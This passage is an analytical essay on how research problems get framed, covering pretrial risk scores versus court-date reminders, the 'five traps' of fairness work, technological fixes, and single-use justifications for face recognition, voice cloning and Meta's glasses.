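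Each choice was reasonable, and most followed from the data CarCorp happened to have, but they still mattered to borrowers. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer but repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, but it might have sent dealers some people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, and they report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics. Their account also does not mention anyone asking the borrowers, who might have defined a good match as a loan they could afford to repay.

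This is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in other projects there. University researchers make the same kind of substitution, even though they don't have to satisfy car dealers. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, a 2023 research agenda, gives the example of turning "creditworthiness" into the probability of missing a loan payment.

Errors in a stand-in can also be hard to detect. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, a model that uses arrests to predict crime will reproduce the difference. Testing the model on more arrest records will not reveal the error, because the test data contain it too. This is a common objection to predictive policing.

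Passi and Barocas also discuss whether the technology itself leads people to ask certain questions. Some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can offer $5,000 to each of four richer students, who pay the rest of their fees. One critic blames the university's goal, since it could have used the same methods to find the most diverse class likely to graduate. Another thinks data mining encourages such schemes. Both may be right, because universities wanted revenue long before they had the software, but could not easily have set a different price for every applicant without it.

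### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes, or "traps", that computer scientists make when they try to build fair systems. Students of computing learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. This lets them use one method for many purposes, but fairness usually depends on the surroundings. The paper's main example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial.

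In the framing trap, developers leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. They may guarantee that a score treats racial groups alike, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. In the portability trap, developers assume that a tool that is fair in one place will be fair in another, though even two courts may differ too much for that to be true. In the formalism trap, they replace fairness with a formula, although legal fairness also depends on reasons and procedure. For example, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may not be.

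The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness at sentencing may start to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical. A team can avoid the other four traps by studying judges, courts and local law and still produce only a better risk score, because a team that starts from the score never has to ask whether the court should use one.

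Selbst and colleagues also borrow an idea from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who noticed that people sometimes declare a problem solved after redefining it to fit the solution they already have. If its model had worked, CarCorp might have done this by announcing better leads based on better guesses about credit scores.

The paper uses examples to argue that the five traps exist, but it does not measure how often researchers fall into them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, later helped organise the workshop that contrasted technology-first with community-first research, so the two works are not independent evidence. The paper also accepts that avoiding the traps makes tools harder to reuse, since a tool fitted closely to one court is less suited to the next.

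### Technological fixes and solutionism

Some people defend the preference for technical answers. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). The next year, he argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) that such fixes are often the most practical way to deal with social problems.

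Weinberg thought that social problems exist because many people behave in harmful ways, and that persuading all of them to change is slow and often fails. A technological fix requires fewer decisions. A safer car protects people in a crash even if nobody has persuaded the driver to stay sober. A woman decides once to have an intrauterine device fitted, but she would have to remember the pill every day. If nuclear power could make seawater drinkable cheaply, Californians would not have to use less water. Weinberg also asked what right experts had to tell people to give up their lawns and swimming pools.

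He conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. They would never take the place of law, education and persuasion, he wrote, but they would give people more options and more time.

In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called solutionism, the habit of recasting complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems" that a computer can solve. LSE's *Book Review* (2013) summarises the main objection, that concentrating on solutions makes it harder to think about what the problem is, or whether there is one.

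Weinberg mostly assumed that people already agreed on the problem and needed a cheaper way to solve it. Morozov questions how they came to agree, and Weinberg's own essay supports him on this point. Weinberg wrote that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" often focuses attention on the problem it solves, and that people would probably have worried less about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He also urged the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems, partly because it already had them. He ran one of those laboratories, so he had an interest in the recommendation.

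One of Weinberg's examples, which he called fanciful, shows how a technical fix can fail to address what people are complaining about. Watts, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, had a major uprising in 1965. In Weinberg's example, the government could give every Black family there an air conditioner and free electricity, on the theory that hot weather leads to riots. Many families would have been glad of both, but residents were angry about the police, housing and jobs. Safer cars are a much better example of a technical fix, since hardly anyone disputes that road deaths are a problem, and a seat belt does not stop anyone from also campaigning against drunk driving.

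### Who will miss court?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant, demand money as bail, or order detention until trial. People who cannot afford bail may stay in jail for months without a conviction. Many courts adopted risk scores to make release depend less on wealth. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) names New Jersey and North Carolina among the states that used scores for this purpose. In May 2017, five organisations that represent or support defence lawyers jointly endorsed validated risk scores.

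To build a score, researchers train a model on the records of defendants whom judges released, so that it can estimate each person's chance of missing court. They often judge the model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to a randomly chosen person who attended. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The research problem becomes raising the AUC while keeping the errors fair between racial groups.

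The data limit what a score can mean. Past records usually do not show why a defendant missed court, so someone who fled the country and someone whose bus was late may both count as having failed to appear. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reported that 27 researchers had signed a statement against using such tools to reduce jail populations. The researchers objected that many of these tools define flight and danger too broadly.

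In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations signed The Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, which called on courts to end money bail and release most defendants without using scores. For courts that kept using scores, it set out six principles. A score should never recommend detention, only release or a full hearing. It should express the chance that a defendant will succeed, not fail, and defence lawyers should be able to inspect and challenge it. The signatories also wanted courts to stop using any tool that did not measurably reduce the number of people in jail. They argued that no algorithm can determine how much risk justifies detention, because that is a political decision.

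The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which had paid bail for more than 3,000 people, signed The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. In it, the fund said that New York's score had rated 88 percent of its clients a moderate to high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95 percent had made all their court dates. These figures are better evidence that the court had set its threshold for release too high than that the score ranked people badly. "Moderate risk" might mean a one-in-ten chance of missing court, and the fund may have chosen reliable clients or helped them to attend.

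Route Fifty noted that some opponents of money bail disagreed with the statement. They had a serious argument, since judges who have no score still predict who will come to court, and nobody can audit a prediction made in a judge's head. But support for scores later weakened. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted them, reversed its position in 2020.

Rachel Foran, the bail fund's managing director, denied that missed court dates were really a problem. To the extent that they were, she said, courts could try calling people to remind them.

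### Why do people miss court?

Researchers had already tested a version of Foran's suggestion in New York. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) studied people who had received a summons for a minor offence such as drinking in public. In 2015, about 40 percent of such defendants, roughly 100,000 people, missed their court date, and the court issued warrants for their arrest. The summons form gave the court date near the bottom, below details such as the defendant's height and weight. It mentioned the arrest warrant only on the back.

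The researchers worked with the mayor's office, the police and the courts to design a new form, with the date and place at the top and the warning on the front. Officers switched to the new forms at different times in 2016, mostly when they finished a pad of old ones. The researchers compared the last people to receive an old form from an officer with the first to receive a new one from the same officer. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, is convincing because the two groups had similar offences and past attendance. The new form cut missed court dates from 47 percent to 40.8 percent.

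A separate randomised trial included 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Some received no text messages, and the rest received three in the week before court. The messages reduced absences from 37.9 percent to 29.9 percent, or by about a fifth. Messages that mentioned the arrest warrant worked best. The researchers estimate that the new form and the messages together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in three years. Texting everyone who receives a summons would cost the city about $4,500 a year.

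Only about 11 percent of defendants had given a phone number, and people from neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to do so. The trial's results therefore apply more to people the police could reach than to other defendants. These defendants were also accused of very minor offences, for which New York does not usually detain anyone before trial.

A later trial covered more serious cases, including felonies. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive text reminders or none. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them. The share later jailed for missing court was 6.2 percent without reminders and 4.8 percent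 with them, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Reminders cost about 60 cents per case.

Earlier trials of court-date reminders had mixed results. Of the five that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, two found clear reductions in missed court dates. Two others found smaller reductions and one found a slight increase, but these three results could have been due to chance. Reminders also do little for people who lack transport or childcare, or cannot leave work.

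Simple measures like these may have come late because people assumed that defendants missed court on purpose. In a survey experiment by Fishbane and colleagues, members of the public thought missing court was more likely to be deliberate than missing a doctor's appointment or forgetting a bill. They were also less willing to choose reminders over heavier penalties for missing court. But most of the judges, lawyers and other professionals in a separate survey preferred reminders.

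The New York trial was based on a better question about missed court dates, but it was not community-first research. Fishbane and colleagues name city and state agencies as partners, but not defendants. Defendants might have asked why drinking in public should lead to a court date at all. In 2017 New York made many minor offences eligible for civil summonses, which do not lead to an arrest warrant when someone misses court. Absences did not rise substantially after the change.

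A funder may also support more than one framing. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation supported the New York research in *Using Behavioral Science to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Cooke, Diop and colleagues, 2018). It also developed the Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used pretrial risk scores.

### A toy comparison

The numbers in this example are invented, but reminders had a similar effect in New York and Santa Clara. Of 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss court if the judge released everyone and did nothing else. One court detains the 200 people with the highest risk scores, of whom 80 would have missed court. Another court releases everyone and sends reminders, which cut absences by a fifth.

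| | Detain the 200 highest scores | Send reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Absences prevented | 80 | 40 |
| People jailed | 200 | 0 |
| People jailed who would have come | 120 | 0 |

A court should choose detention if it counts only absences, but if it also counts time in jail, it has to decide how the two compare. Detention prevents 40 more absences and jails 200 people, or five people for each extra absence prevented. Few judges would accept that to prevent a missed hearing about a minor theft, though some might if the defendants were likely to flee a murder trial.

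Suppose researchers hold a contest to predict who will miss court. Each team lists the 200 people it considers most likely to be absent, and a team whose list includes 100 actual absentees beats one whose list includes 80. A programme that reminds people of their court dates cannot enter, because it does not rank anyone. Even if all 200 people on a team's list would have missed court, a court that jailed everyone on the list would still put 200 people in jail.

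Reminders could make the original model's predictions less accurate, even though more people come to court. If reminders work equally well on everyone, 16 of the 80 absentees among the 200 highest-scoring people will now attend, and the share of this group who miss court will fall from 40 to 32 percent.

The contest also creates a fairness problem. Suppose the 1,000 defendants fall into two groups of 500, and 150 people in group A and 50 in group B would miss court. The score flags 150 people in A, of whom 60 would miss court, and 50 in B, of whom 20 would, and the court detains everyone flagged. The score is equally reliable for both groups, since 40 percent of the people it flags in each would have missed court. But the court jails 90 of the 350 people in A who would have come, or 26 percent, and 30 of the 450 in B, or 7 percent.

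Selbst and colleagues point out that mathematics alone cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off to solve with mathematics is a form of solutionism. The reminder programme avoids this problem because it does not jail anyone, though it may still help one group less if fewer of its members have phones.

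Prediction can be useful under either framing. Suppose the court can also offer 200 free rides, and a ride halves a person's chance of missing court. Giving the rides to the 200 people with the highest scores would prevent 40 absences, while giving them out at random would prevent about 20. This use is compatible with the civil rights groups' statement, in which they accept using a tool to find out what defendants need. A more accurate model would then help more people get to court, instead of helping the court choose whom to jail.

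### Translated platforms and known harms

Participants in the 2023 workshop on community-driven research gave two examples of funders defining a problem differently than communities would have. In one, about social media, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that much of the discussion was about helping marginalised groups use existing platforms, for instance by offering Facebook in their own language. Some participants wanted to reduce their communities' use of these platforms and build alternatives, but said that funders preferred to pay for more languages.

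Translation suits the steps from complaint to score very well, because researchers can collect sentences, compare a program's translations with human ones and report an improvement. A new platform that a community runs for itself would be much harder to score, and it could easily fail because people's friends use other platforms. Translation may also be what many speakers want, since it helps them now. The workshop report acknowledges that disagreements over such choices can divide a community.

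The other example was research to discover harms that people already know about. Participants said that when funders do issue calls on communities' concerns, they often ask researchers to identify harms, though the communities would rather have money to address them. Another study confirming the faults in a tenant screening system may be of little use to a tenant who has complained about them for years.

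The same report, however, defends research that maps harms without offering a solution, and criticises people who dismiss such research. The two positions are compatible if communities lead the mapping and need the results. Figures from several thousand tenants might persuade a court or a regulator when one tenant's experience may not. Before paying for such a study, a funder could ask who still needs convincing and what they would do if convinced.

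### When it helps to start from the technology

Portability is a danger when developers assume that a system that is fair in one setting will be fair in another, but it is also the best argument for technology-first research. A better method for sorting records into two classes can help a hospital, a bank and a charity, none of which could have paid to develop it. If researchers worked only on problems that particular communities brought to them, they might solve similar problems many times and never find the general method.

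Some inventions also find their main uses only after they are built. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, and people soon joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Doctors began using lasers on the retina in 1961. Supermarkets started scanning barcodes with them in 1974, though a funder who asked shop cashiers in 1960 what they needed would not have heard about lasers. Lasers now also carry most of the world's internet traffic through optical fibres.

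The laser had some intended uses from the start. Bell Laboratories described its use for communication in a 1958 patent application, and the Pentagon's research agency funded laser work before anyone had built one. Some of the later users had also needed something like it. Eye surgeons were already treating retinas with bright lamps, and two inventors had patented a barcode in 1952 but had no good light source for reading it. The laser succeeded in these fields because it solved problems that other people had already defined in detail.

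Economists have long debated whether innovation comes mainly from "technology push", in which new knowledge creates new products, or "demand pull", in which buyers' needs direct inventors. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler found that patents for equipment such as railway machinery tended to rise after investment in the industry rose, which suggested that inventors followed demand. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg replied in 1979 that many studies of demand pull had defined demand so loosely that it could explain almost any invention. People have always wanted to cure cancer, so that wish alone cannot explain why a treatment appears in one decade and not another. They concluded that innovation needs both a technical opportunity and a market.

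Demand pull differs from community-first research because demand here comes from people who can pay. A court or county buys a pretrial risk score, and the defendant has no say in the purchase. A company can therefore respond closely to demand and still solve the wrong problem from the defendant's point of view. The tomato harvester likewise met the growers' demand.

Starting from the technology works best when a method is new, could have many uses, and will harm few people if it turns out to have none. An unused laser, for example, wastes a laboratory's money. Researchers do better to start from the problem when they can identify the people affected, those people cannot refuse the result, and nobody has tried simple remedies. Pretrial release meets all three conditions, but the reminders that helped people get to court depended on mobile phones and text messaging, which engineers had developed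 for other purposes.

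## How one beneficial use is made to justify a technology

Researchers who start from a technology still have to tell a funder what it is for. Most technologies have at least one use that hardly anyone would oppose, and naming that use is often enough to justify the work. Face recognition can help the police search a crowd, a shop turn away a banned customer, or a blind person find out who has walked into the room. A proposal that mentioned only the use for blind people would be truthful, but it would leave out most of the likely uses of the research.

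Venkatasubramanian and colleagues link this justification to technology-first research. People point to one beneficial use of a product, even if it mostly causes harm, instead of asking whether it should exist. The workshop report cites Chancey Fleet, a blind educator who teaches assistive technology at the New York Public Library. Fleet objected that others had used blind people's needs to justify widespread face recognition without consulting any of them, and wrote that disabled people value "freedom from surveillance as much as anyone".

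### The missing premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The technology helps group G with purpose P.
2. P matters.
3. Therefore, someone should develop or release the technology.

A person can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on four more that usually go unstated:

- The people in G want the technology.
- Nothing less harmful would serve P about as well.
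- G cannot have the benefit unless other people can use the technology for other purposes.
- The benefit to G outweighs the harm from those other uses.

Developers can often separate the uses of face recognition. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, released in 2017, let blind users teach it the faces of people they knew. If an app like this meets blind people's needs, those needs are a reason to build it, but not to build a system that can name strangers.

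Separating a beneficial use from other uses is harder in academic research. A company can refuse a customer, but once a researcher publishes a general method, anyone can use it. Researchers who want to help blind people can still choose a narrow problem, such as recognising a few dozen familiar faces on a phone. Solving that problem would help blind people much more than better recognition of strangers in a crowd would, and it would be much less useful to the police.

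### What blind people asked for

The workshop report relies on one social media post by Fleet and doesn't name a company that made the argument. Meta's camera glasses are a better-documented case. In February 2026 The New York Times reported on a Meta memo about Name Tag, a feature that would let the glasses identify people. According to MacRumors (2026), Meta had planned to offer it to attendees of a conference for the blind before releasing it to the public, though the conference release never happened. In the memo, Meta also welcomed a political climate in which likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

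In June, Meta removed face recognition code from its smart glasses app a day after WIRED found it, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's discovery. A month later, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind users' top request was to know who was in the room. Hutchinson's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) quotes him as adding that they meant people they knew and were not asking for a central database of faces.

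By Bosworth's own account, the request was narrow. Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, writes that the feature would apparently have identified either a user's connections on Meta's platforms or anyone with a public account there. Recognising connections would largely meet the request, but naming any stranger with a public Instagram account would go far beyond it. Aboulafia also points out that the glasses film blind people, who cannot see the small light that shows when someone is recording.

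Many blind people nevertheless want tools that tell them about faces, as a dispute over the app Be My Eyes showed in 2023. The app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, and that year it added Be My AI, which used an OpenAI model to describe photographs. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people began testing the tool in March. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

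During the test, OpenAI's model began to blur faces or leave them out of descriptions. Arguments in Facebook groups became very angry, according to Redmond, who thought some of the reaction irrational but did not call the anger unjustified. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that users were asking for faces to be described, not identified. Without descriptions, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

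OpenAI accepted this distinction and said it was designing the system to describe people without naming them. In its internal tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone. *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App* (Wiberg, 2024) quotes Bryan Bashin, the blind vice chair of Be My Eyes, as saying that feedback from 19,000 testers had convinced OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions. The letter also asked users to let Be My Eyes share their video calls for AI training, so the company had a reason to stress users' influence. But OpenAI had already acknowledged the testers' "impassioned comments" in 2023.

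As of August 2026, Be My AI describes faces but does not identify anyone, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. It doesn't describe faces for users in Illinois, where a 2008 law restricts companies' collection of face scans. Be My Eyes believes that its descriptions are legal there but is avoiding the risk of a lawsuit.

Fleet's objection is compatible with the testers' demand, because companies can use a group as an excuse even when many of its members want the tool. Fleet told EFF, a digital rights group, that many blind people were getting "authentic value" from Be My AI, but warned that it invents some details and omits others. A company's money does not make the demand insincere either. The American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* advertises demonstrations and support sessions partly funded by a Meta grant. The grant is a reason to discount the council's endorsement,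 but people who attend may still find the glasses useful.

### A toy calculation

Suppose people would use a technology a million times a year, and 10,000 of those uses would help someone in G. Each of these uses is worth +50. Each of the other 990,000 does a little harm, worth −1. The total value of general release is then 500,000 − 990,000 = −490,000.

A licence that allowed only the beneficial use would give a total of +500,000. Some people would get around it, but if a tenth of the harmful uses still happened, the total would be 500,000 − 99,000 = +401,000. It would stay positive until about half of the harmful uses happened. The benefit to G therefore supports licensing the technology, not releasing it generally.

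General release would also have a positive total if each beneficial use were worth more than 99, or if 2 percent of uses were beneficial instead of 1 percent.

| Assumptions | General release | Licence with a tenth of harmful uses leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 good uses, worth 50 each | −490,000 | +401,000 |
| 20,000 good uses, worth 50 each | +20,000 | +902,000 |
| 10,000 good uses, worth 120 each | +210,000 | +1,101,000 |
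| Same, but the licence allows only a quarter of the good uses | +210,000 | +201,000 |

A positive total is not enough to justify general release, because licensing may produce a higher one. In the last row, general release has the higher total because the licence shuts out most of the people it was meant for, perhaps through cost or paperwork. Real licences can fail in this way, so their designers should check whether the intended users can get a licence, as well as whether other people can evade the requirement.

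Nobody has reliable values to put into such a table for face recognition. The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses, as was the case with the tomato harvester. But it shows which facts a funder would need: how many uses are harmful, how well a restriction would work, and how many beneficiaries the restriction would exclude.

### Missing children in Delhi

In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the city's police to use face recognition to find missing children, and only for that purpose, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020). Bachpan Bachao Andolan, a children's rights group, estimated that India had almost 200,000 missing children and about 90,000 in care institutions. Comparing each missing child's photograph with that of each child in care would take 18 billion comparisons, so the group reasonably called the task almost impossible by hand.

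The first results covered 6 to 10 April, when police checked 45,000 children in children's homes and recognised 2,930, according to a ministry affidavit reported by NewsMobile. Identity Week wrote that officers were still reuniting these children with their families, so 2,930 is the number of matches, not reunions.

But the police later told the court that the system's accuracy was 2 percent in 2018, and it was below 1 percent in 2019, according to Panoptic, a project of the Internet Freedom Foundation that tracks face recognition in India. The ministry also told the court that the system mistook boys for girls, HuffPost India reported. None of these accounts defines accuracy. If it meant the share of matches that were correct, the April trial would have found only about 59 children.

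By the end of 2019, there were reports that the police were using face recognition on people protesting against a new citizenship law. In February 2020 the police answered the foundation's request for official information. They cited the missing-children case as their legal basis but said they were using the technology for police investigations. India's home minister told parliament that software had identified more than 1,900 faces from that year's riots in Delhi. Tripathi and Jain, in *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*, list further uses after violence in 2021 and 2022. They call this "function creep", the gradual expansion of a system beyond its first purpose.

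The search for children did not require any of this. Police could compare photographs from children's homes with photographs of missing children without putting a camera on a street. Investigating a riot is also a legitimate and serious police task, but it needs its own justification, which would have to address mistaken matches, for example. Tripathi and Jain report that the police treated any similarity above 80 percent as a positive result, without explaining the threshold, and might still investigate weaker matches.

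The Delhi Police eventually gave themselves a broader legal basis with an order of June 2022, which authorised face recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals", according to The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny*. By 2026 their network included about 25,000 cameras. The OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the police had identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records at a protest site.

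Officers there also wore Meta's glasses. Meta had once planned to introduce the glasses' face recognition feature to blind people. The government's lawyer told the court that police routinely record protests to keep order and that protesters film the police too. But protesters cannot check the faces they film against a police database.

### Voices for people losing their speech

Many people with motor neurone disease lose the ability to speak. Speech devices with standard voices let them communicate, but some want to sound like themselves, which requires a copy of their own voice. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI copy of her earlier voice. Some people who lose their speech clearly want this technology, and it has no close substitute for this use.

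The same technology can copy someone's voice without permission. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Criminals have also used cloned voices to pose as relatives who urgently need money.

Developers can partly separate the beneficial uses of voice cloning from fraud. Apple's Personal Voice, released in 2023, asked users to read random phrases aloud for about 15 minutes and built the voice on their device. A fraudster would struggle to get a victim to do this. But people who have already lost their speech can't do it, so the safeguard excludes some of those with the strongest need.

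OpenAI's Voice Engine, announced in March 2024, needed only a 15-second recording to recreate a voice. Doctors in Rhode Island used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using a video she had made for a school project. OpenAI limited access to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the original speaker's consent. Under a similar arrangement, clinics could vouch for patients who have only old recordings.

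Other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public, so OpenAI's restraint probably prevented little fraud. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested products from six companies and found that four of the companies had no effective technical check that the speaker had consented. Those companies could defend selling to anyone by citing audiobooks, dubbing and other legitimate uses, which should also be weighed. Patients' needs alone would justify only a service that checks consent and accepts old recordings through a clinic.

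### Exceptions in the EU's AI Act

European Union law treats different uses of live face recognition separately. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using it, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in 16 listed kinds of serious crime.

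Even then, a country must first pass a law allowing such use. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and each use must be limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can begin at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. No one may make a decision that harms a person legally based only on a match.

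A missing child would therefore justify searching for that child, but not scanning a peaceful protest for people with criminal records. This is close to the licence in the toy calculation, where each beneficial purpose justifies permission only for itself.

Approval for one use could still lead to others. To find one child in a live crowd, the software has to scan everybody, and the cameras must be in place before the child disappears. A later government would inherit the equipment and could try to loosen the rules. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification without exceptions, but national governments wanted exceptions, and the final law, the AI Act, was a compromise. The act is also less strict about searches of recorded footage, like those used to investigate the Delhi riots, and it does not apply to national security.

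### Condemning a technology for one harmful use

Some critics make the same mistake in reverse. They show that a technology allows a serious harm and conclude that nobody should have it, without asking whether a narrower restriction would prevent the harm or what benefits a ban would remove. In August 2026, British news outlets called Meta's glasses "pervert glasses" amid complaints that men were using them to film women. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, replied in a letter to the Guardian that most people who bought the glasses from him had a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. According to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), one customer who can barely read uses them to hear letters and medicine labels read aloud. Brassington's patients now feared that strangers would suspect them of misusing the glasses.

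One optometrist's customers are weak evidence of who buys the glasses in general. Köver (2026), in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*, puts worldwide sales at more than 7 million, and most buyers are probably not disabled. But a ban would harm those who are. Aestumanda (2026), a disabled writer who cannot hold a smartphone, uses the glasses to make calls and listen to messages. Aestumanda agrees that nobody should have to accept covert recording, but objects that much of the debate treats the benefits as trivial.

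A campaign against a particular use avoids much of this problem. In April 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined more than 70 organisations in asking Meta to abandon face recognition in its glasses. The glasses need a camera to read a menu or a medicine label aloud, but they don't need to identify anyone. Abandoning face recognition would still disappoint blind people who want to know which of their friends are in the room, unless Meta offered a version that recognised only people who had agreed to it.

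Evidence about one use can also mislead when people apply it to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, linked to mistaken matches in the United States by March 2026. One man spent 17 months in jail. These cases are strong evidence against letting police rely on a weak match, but not against using software to tell a blind woman whether her daughter is smiling in a photograph. Similarly, a link between a computer vision paper and a surveillance patent would be a poor reason to stop work that also helps cars brake for pedestrians.

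Lawmakers in Illinois could help blind residents by stating clearly that the state's law on face scans allows descriptions of faces. Elsewhere, the provider decides whether to offer them. Bendel (2024) found that Be My AI gave blind people new independence but left them dependent on the morality of its developers, who can deny them certain descriptions. Sighted people can see the faces in a room without asking a company, so blind people lose the most when a company withholds descriptions from everyone.

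## Who takes part in setting priorities, and what changes when affected people do

The people who tested Be My AI persuaded OpenAI to change a tool it had already built. They would have needed a say much earlier, when funders were choosing topics and proposals, to influence which tools researchers develop. Affected people have had that say more often in medicine than in computing, and researchers have measured some of the results.

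### Who holds the seats

Affected people could serve on advisory councils, in the groups that draft solicitations, on review panels and on conference committees.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the US president on policy affecting agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). President Trump appointed the first 13 members of the current council in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. At least nine of the members were billionaires, according to Scientific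 American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*.

In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists. Of the seven from industry, five ran research or technology departments and only two were chief executives. The current council's balance may change, because it can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the members would come from industry, academia and government, but did not mention civil society.

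Executives can tell a president which technologies are close to working. But Zuckerberg's company also decides what outside researchers can learn about Instagram, and Huang's company sells the chips that AI laboratories need. None of the 13 appointees comes from a union, a patient group or any other civil society organisation. Taylor describes earlier councils as mixtures of university researchers and company experts, so this is not much of a change; the 2026 appointments mainly replaced professors with executives.

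In July 2026 the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, appointed 20 people from research, energy financing, AI and cybersecurity to its own advisory board (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board*).

These councils only advise. Agency staff and reviewers have more direct control over grants, but the National Science Foundation keeps its reviewers' identities confidential, so outsiders cannot easily count how many come from companies or affected groups. Conferences publish their organisers' names, so Abdalla and Abdalla could look up who organised the workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019. All but one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured four heads of AI from big banks. Having one such organiser does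 not mean that a company controlled the workshop, and the pattern may have changed since 2019.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice for AI. It later admitted many nonprofits, which made up more than half of its 100-plus members by October 2020, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), a VentureBeat report. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had joined about a year earlier. The Partnership's membership had the balanced mix of business and civil society representatives that Access Now had called essential in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*.

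Access Now resigned from the Partnership anyway. In its letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership had published an educational guide to face recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it.

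The disagreement over a ban is weak evidence that Access Now lacked influence. A member can argue for a ban, get a fair hearing and lose, and agreement was unlikely in a group that included companies with face recognition products. The complaint about consultation is more serious, because nonprofits could outnumber companies in the Partnership without any company having to answer them or change a product.

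Other members may have had a better experience. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, announced when it joined that it would co-chair a working group, starting with AI and the media. A co-chair can influence what a group discusses and publishes, though not necessarily what Facebook does afterwards.

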